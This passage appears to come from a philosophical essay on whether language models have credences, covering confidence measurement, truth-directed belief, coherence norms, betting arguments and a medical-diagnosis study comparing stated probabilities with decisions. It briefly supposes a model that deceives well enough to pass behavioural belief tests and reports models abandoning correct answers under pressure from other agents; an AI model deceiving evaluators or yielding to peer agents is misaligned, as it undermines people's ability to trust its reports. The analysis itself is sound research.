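Any credences a model has are also hard to measure. A model samples its stated confidence at random, so the figure can vary between trials. Counting answers over many trials reduces this noise, but the counts depend on settings the user chooses, such as how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. Keeling and Street think sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities could avoid this distortion, but they see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should match a credence.

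*Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that such counts poorly predicted how firmly a model would hold to its answers. The experiment used 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all thirty trials, which the counting method would treat as a credence of 1. Adding misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, reduced accuracy to 33.8 per cent. No evidence can lower a credence of 1 under Bayes' rule, so either the count overstated the model's confidence or the model did not conditionalize.

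The count could easily have overstated the model's credence. An answer with a probability of 0.97 has a 40 per cent chance of appearing in all thirty trials. If someone with a credence of 0.97 then hears from five independent sources, each of which favours a rival answer by three to one, her credence should fall to about 0.12. A model whose confidence collapses under pressure from others may therefore have had a credence and updated it properly, if it had reason to trust them.

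Inferring a model's credence in a proposition from its token probabilities requires a rule that connects the two. Hofweber and colleagues divide the probability of assent by the total probability of assent and dissent. Keeling and Street reject this rule because it leaves out answers such as "probably", which express an opinion without being a plain yes or no. If a model answers "probably" 98 per cent of the time, and "yes" and "no" 1 per cent each, the rule gives it a credence of 0.5.

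Hofweber and colleagues exclude remarks about confidence because they want to ask whether a model that says it is quite sure has a high credence, and the question would be circular if the remark helped to define the credence. This is a good reason, but in the example the exclusion makes the whole measurement depend on two answers that the model rarely gives.

### Whether belief must aim at truth

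A state can carry information without being a belief, as tracks in snow carry information about animals. Hofweber and colleagues, in the November 2025 revision of their paper, grant for the sake of argument that a language model's internal states not only carry information but also represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. On their account, a state is a belief only if truth is part of its standard of correctness. For example, a person who believes that he is head chef at a French restaurant has a defective belief if he is not, even if it makes him more confident in the kitchen. If he only imagines that he is head chef, he makes no mistake.

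Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only on ordinary text has no credences. Its internal states are supposed to help it predict text, so a false picture of the world would serve that purpose better than a true one if it predicted the text better. They conclude that such a model is arational and that coherence norms do not apply to it. Further training that rewards true answers can make truth part of the standard for the model's internal states. Connecting the model to a camera might do the same, as might training it on text that developers selected for its truth. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters can only reward what they believe to be true, and leave open how closely a state must be connected to truth to count as a belief.

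Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, deny that we can infer how a system works from what it was trained to do. Natural selection favours leaving offspring, yet people track the truth in many matters as a by-product. This comparison is a problem for Hofweber and colleagues, because if training on text makes prediction the only standard for a model's states, natural selection should make reproduction the only standard for human ones. If truth became the standard for human beliefs because accurate beliefs were useful, it might have become the standard for a text predictor's states for the same reason.

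If coherence norms apply only to models trained to be truthful, then drift in a base model is arational, while drift in an assistant could be irrational. Falck and colleagues found the most problems in instruction-tuned models, to which the norms would apply. But Hofweber and colleagues caution against being quick to call these models irrational. An assistant has also learned from text that contradicts itself, so its incoherent answers could show how well it learned that text.

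To separate these explanations, researchers need to control how coherent the training text is. Peter Hase and colleagues did this by training a model from scratch on partly artificial text. According to Hofweber and colleagues, the model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was, which suggests that incoherent answers can come from learning the text faithfully. Attempts to revise the model's beliefs fell far short of ideal Bayesian updating.

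For models with truth-directed training, Hofweber and colleagues use James Joyce's accuracy argument to defend coherence at a single time. If a set of credences breaks the laws of probability, some other set that obeys them is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. But they deny that conditionalization applies to language models yet, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a model.

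If their denial is correct, no updating test has normative force, so it matters how good their reason is. They say that people get evidence by perceiving the world and by learning from others in conversation. A prompt that reports a patient's test results looks much like conversation, and the models in Akke and colleagues' study chose experiments and received measurements. If these models have beliefs that aim at truth, it is hard to see what more evidence would require. Greaves and Wallace's argument for planning to conditionalize starts from accuracy, as Joyce's argument does, so anyone who accepts Joyce's argument for such models already accepts most of what is needed to justify the updating norm.

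### Coherence as one requirement among four

Herrmann and Levinstein ask when it helps to describe an internal state of a model as a belief. They set four requirements:

- **Accuracy:** the state should mostly be right about settled questions that one expects the model to know.
- **Coherence:** it should roughly obey logic and probability, extend to compound sentences, and stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence.
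- **Uniformity:** one method of reading the state should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces its output.

A state can meet each of these conditions to some degree, and meeting one is not enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to distinguish true sentences from false ones accurately. On a set of common facts, their probes were right over 80 per cent of the time, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

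Collin Burns and colleagues looked for coherence instead, and their method also proved fragile. Many other properties of sentences are as coherent as truth. For example, the sentences that are true in one other possible world never contradict one another, but a model could mark these sentences without believing them.

Herrmann and Levinstein do not include coherence over time among their four requirements. They note that philosophers agree much less about it than about coherence at one time, and that researchers still lack good ways to compare a network's beliefs at different moments. They allow that some such requirement may be reasonable within a single conversation. A failed updating test can still count against a model under their requirement of coherence at one time, if Skyrms is right that a plan not to conditionalize already conflicts with current credences.

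### How incoherent is too incoherent?

The fact that a model's figures do not fit together as probability requires is not enough to show that they are not credences, because the same reasoning would show that people have no credences either. The forecasters studied by Augenblick and Rabin moved their probabilities too much, and nobody concludes that they had no opinions about world events. Anyone who denies that models have credences on these grounds needs to specify how much incoherence is too much, and why.

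Full coherence is too high a standard. Dragonevskiy points out that checking whether a large set of logically related credences is coherent is an NP-complete problem, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. A limited thinker may keep pairs or triples of claims consistent, but not everything it believes.

Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that next-word predictors must be exploitable. He says their forecasts about the world will be open to a Dutch book and their choices will be cyclic, because choosing a likely description of an action differs from choosing a valuable action. He thinks this casts doubt on how far they can be agents. But people are not ideally rational either, so his conclusion does not rule out beliefs. Andrews and Sarkar's measurements also showed that the size of the problem varies a great deal between models.

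Herrmann and Levinstein give a better reason for a threshold. Coherence lets an interpreter say that a model sees the world in roughly one way. If a model gave very different answers about whether seven is larger than two and whether two is smaller than seven, there would be no good answer to what it believes. This suggests comparing how much a score changes when the evidence changes with how much it changes when only the wording does. The scores in Kim and Kang's experiment changed a lot when only the prompt changed. If strong evidence changed them much less, they would mostly reflect the prompt.

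By this standard, failing the same test can mean different things for different models. If a strong model, like those whose answers Smolin and Wilder found consistent, misjudges the weight of a test result, it has updated a stable opinion badly, whereas a weak model may have no stable opinion to update.

The kind of error also matters to whether a model has credences. A person who counts her prior twice must already have a credence. But if a note about coffee changes a model's forecast of share prices, as Andrews and Sarkar found, the change gives no reason to think the model had a settled credence about those prices.

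The view that having credences is a matter of degree avoids drawing a single line between having them and lacking them, and explains why confidence can be firm on one subject and flimsy on another. Xu and colleagues checked, for each fact, whether a model also knew about eight related facts. Using only facts that the model had answered correctly every time, they compared the 35 per cent whose related facts it knew best with the 35 per cent whose related facts it knew worst. Under pressure from other agents, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell by 16 points on the well-connected facts and 26 on the others, while the accuracy of a Qwen3 model trained to reason fell by 11 and 23. A well-connected opinion ought to be harder to overturn, so some of the models' answers behave more like beliefs than others.

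### Coherence without credence

Coherent probabilities alone are poor evidence that a model has credences. A network with random weights has learned nothing, yet its token probabilities are coherent by the chain rule. A model that gave every claim and its negation a probability of 0.5 each could not be guaranteed a loss by bets on a claim and its negation. The same is true of a model that gave each claim a probability of 1 and its negation 0, no matter how many of the claims were false.

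Dragonevskiy ran into both problems. When he trained models only to avoid losing bets, half the runs ended in uninformative answers, and he had to add a term that rewarded calibration. In his experiments, 7-billion-parameter models showed almost no measurable incoherence but had nearly maximal confidence on most questions. He proposes defining a model's degree of understanding by how little a trader of limited power can win from it. These cases count against the definition, because a model can avoid losing to such a trader without understanding anything. He himself says that coherence is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient.

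What these examples lack is a connection between the figures and anything that the model does.

### Stated beliefs and decisions

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* looks for that connection in medical diagnosis. It tested GPT-5 (at minimal and high reasoning effort), DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 4 Scout. In one conversation, a model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, with the same information, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out, or declined to decide. The four sets of cases covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children.

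A language model can't be paid to report its beliefs honestly, and its preferences are unknown. The researchers therefore assumed only that an agent tends to choose actions it values more, with some random variation. They asked whether any such agent could have the stated probabilities as its beliefs and still make the same decisions as the model.

If a model's stated probability is the credence behind its decisions, it should reflect all the information the model has about the diagnosis. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent probability of being ill, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses 40, of whom 20 are ill, and clears 60, of whom 10 are ill. The stated probability is well calibrated, but the model's decisions use information that it leaves out, because they separate a group with a 50 per cent risk from one with a 17 per cent risk.

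In all 16 combinations of model and data set, the researchers found that the model's decision carried information about the true diagnosis that its stated belief did not. The gain was often modest. Using the decision as well as the stated belief reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15 per cent for Llama and about 5 or 6 per cent for each of the other models. For DeepSeek and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average reduction was too uncertain to rule out zero.

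This need not mean that the model had a different belief when it decided. If the same credence governed both responses but the model reported it with some random error, the decision would still improve the prediction by providing more evidence about that credence. Correcting the stated probabilities for poor calibration did not remove the effect, but that correction cannot remove random error.

Beliefs should also guide action, so decisions should shift in a consistent direction as the stated risk rises. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations. In six others, the results were compatible with no shift at some levels of risk, and for Llama on childhood fever, decisions shifted in the wrong direction. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that stated beliefs are just text, unconnected to the model's other behavior.

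The study also checked whether stated beliefs average correctly over a fact that the prompt does not disclose. For example, a model might give a patient a 30 per cent chance of diabetes without knowing her blood sugar. If it gives a high reading a probability of one half, and puts the risk at 50 per cent with a high reading and 20 per cent without one, its average is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35,

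which does not match the 0.30 it started with.

This is the fixed-event condition applied to stated beliefs. The weights are the model's own probabilities for the undisclosed fact, so poor calibration cannot cause a failure here, although it can with the Martingale Score. The gaps were usually much larger than those of a statistical model fitted to the true frequencies, and no language model was consistently best. Random variation in the answers could explain part of the gaps. Omitting a reading from the prompt might also imply that nobody thought it worth taking, which would itself be information.

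Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on the averaging test, so stated beliefs can influence decisions without being coherent. This fits incoherent credences better than no credences. It also means that a single scale can't capture belief-likeness, because a model can rank high on using its stated beliefs in decisions and low on coherence.

The behavioural evidence has limits. An agent that reported random probabilities and acted at random would pass the test for extra information, and a clever enough deceiver could pass both decision tests. The researchers therefore say that passing fails to refute the stated belief but doesn't prove it. Even a perfect match between stated probabilities and behaviour would leave open whether a model has credences for Keeling and Street, who require a mental state that causes behaviour, though it would come close to settling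 the question for someone who thinks that having a credence just is acting in a suitable pattern.

### Who holds the beliefs?

The betting argument applies only to someone who has credences now and a plan for revising them later. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that each new conversation with a model starts from the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. The weights persist, but a conversation does not change them.

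Suppose a researcher asks a model about a patient in one conversation and asks again in another, with a test result added. The model does not get its second answer by revising the first, so the conversations are more like two alternative possibilities than two successive times. This alone does not defeat the betting argument, because that argument compares current credences with a plan for each way things could go, and the model's fixed weights determine how it will respond in each case.

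But a fixed response is not necessarily a plan. Delia could foresee that drinking would change her mind about kebabs without intending to let it, and a model may not predict its response at all. A researcher who has already run both conversations could use the results to design profitable bets, but these would not show that the model is incoherent, because they would rely on information the model didn't have.

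A researcher could test for a plan within one conversation by asking the model for the probability of diabetes given a high reading, asking what probability it would state if it learned that the reading was high, and then revealing a high reading. If the model answers 60 per cent, predicts that it will state 40, and then states 40, it may be like the agent who lost 0.10 to the bookie. To rule out a case like Delia's, the researcher would also have to ask whether the model regards 40 as the right response. If the model instead predicts 60 and then states 40, it has departed from its plan, and the betting argument does not cover that case.

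Two conversations can also contain the same evidence in different words, as when Gemini's separate election forecasts added up to more than 100 per cent. Christensen's couple could reasonably disagree about rain because each had their own opinion, but that reason doesn't apply to two conversations with one model, which start from the same weights. Inconsistent answers across them are more like one person answering the same question differently because she has forgotten her earlier answer. The inconsistency is a fault in her opinions at one time, or in how someone measures them, and is weak evidence about how she updates.

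Easwaran and Stern's criterion is more lenient because it applies only where the holders of the credences can coordinate. Separate conversations cannot pass messages to each other, so they can coordinate only in advance, through training such as Dragonevskiy's. Someone who lets a model trade in many conversations at once has a reason to want this coordination, whoever holds the credences, because all the losses come out of the same account.

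The case for treating a model as a single agent is much stronger within one conversation. The context serves as a memory that includes the model's earlier answers, and the task usually stays the same. Pal and colleagues' models still had their first diagnosis in context when they received the rest of the patient's record, so their failures are more plausible examples of incoherent updating than conflicting answers to fresh prompts are. Herrmann and Levinstein expect coherence over time to matter more as models acquire lasting memory, which would let a plan made in one conversation carry over to the next.
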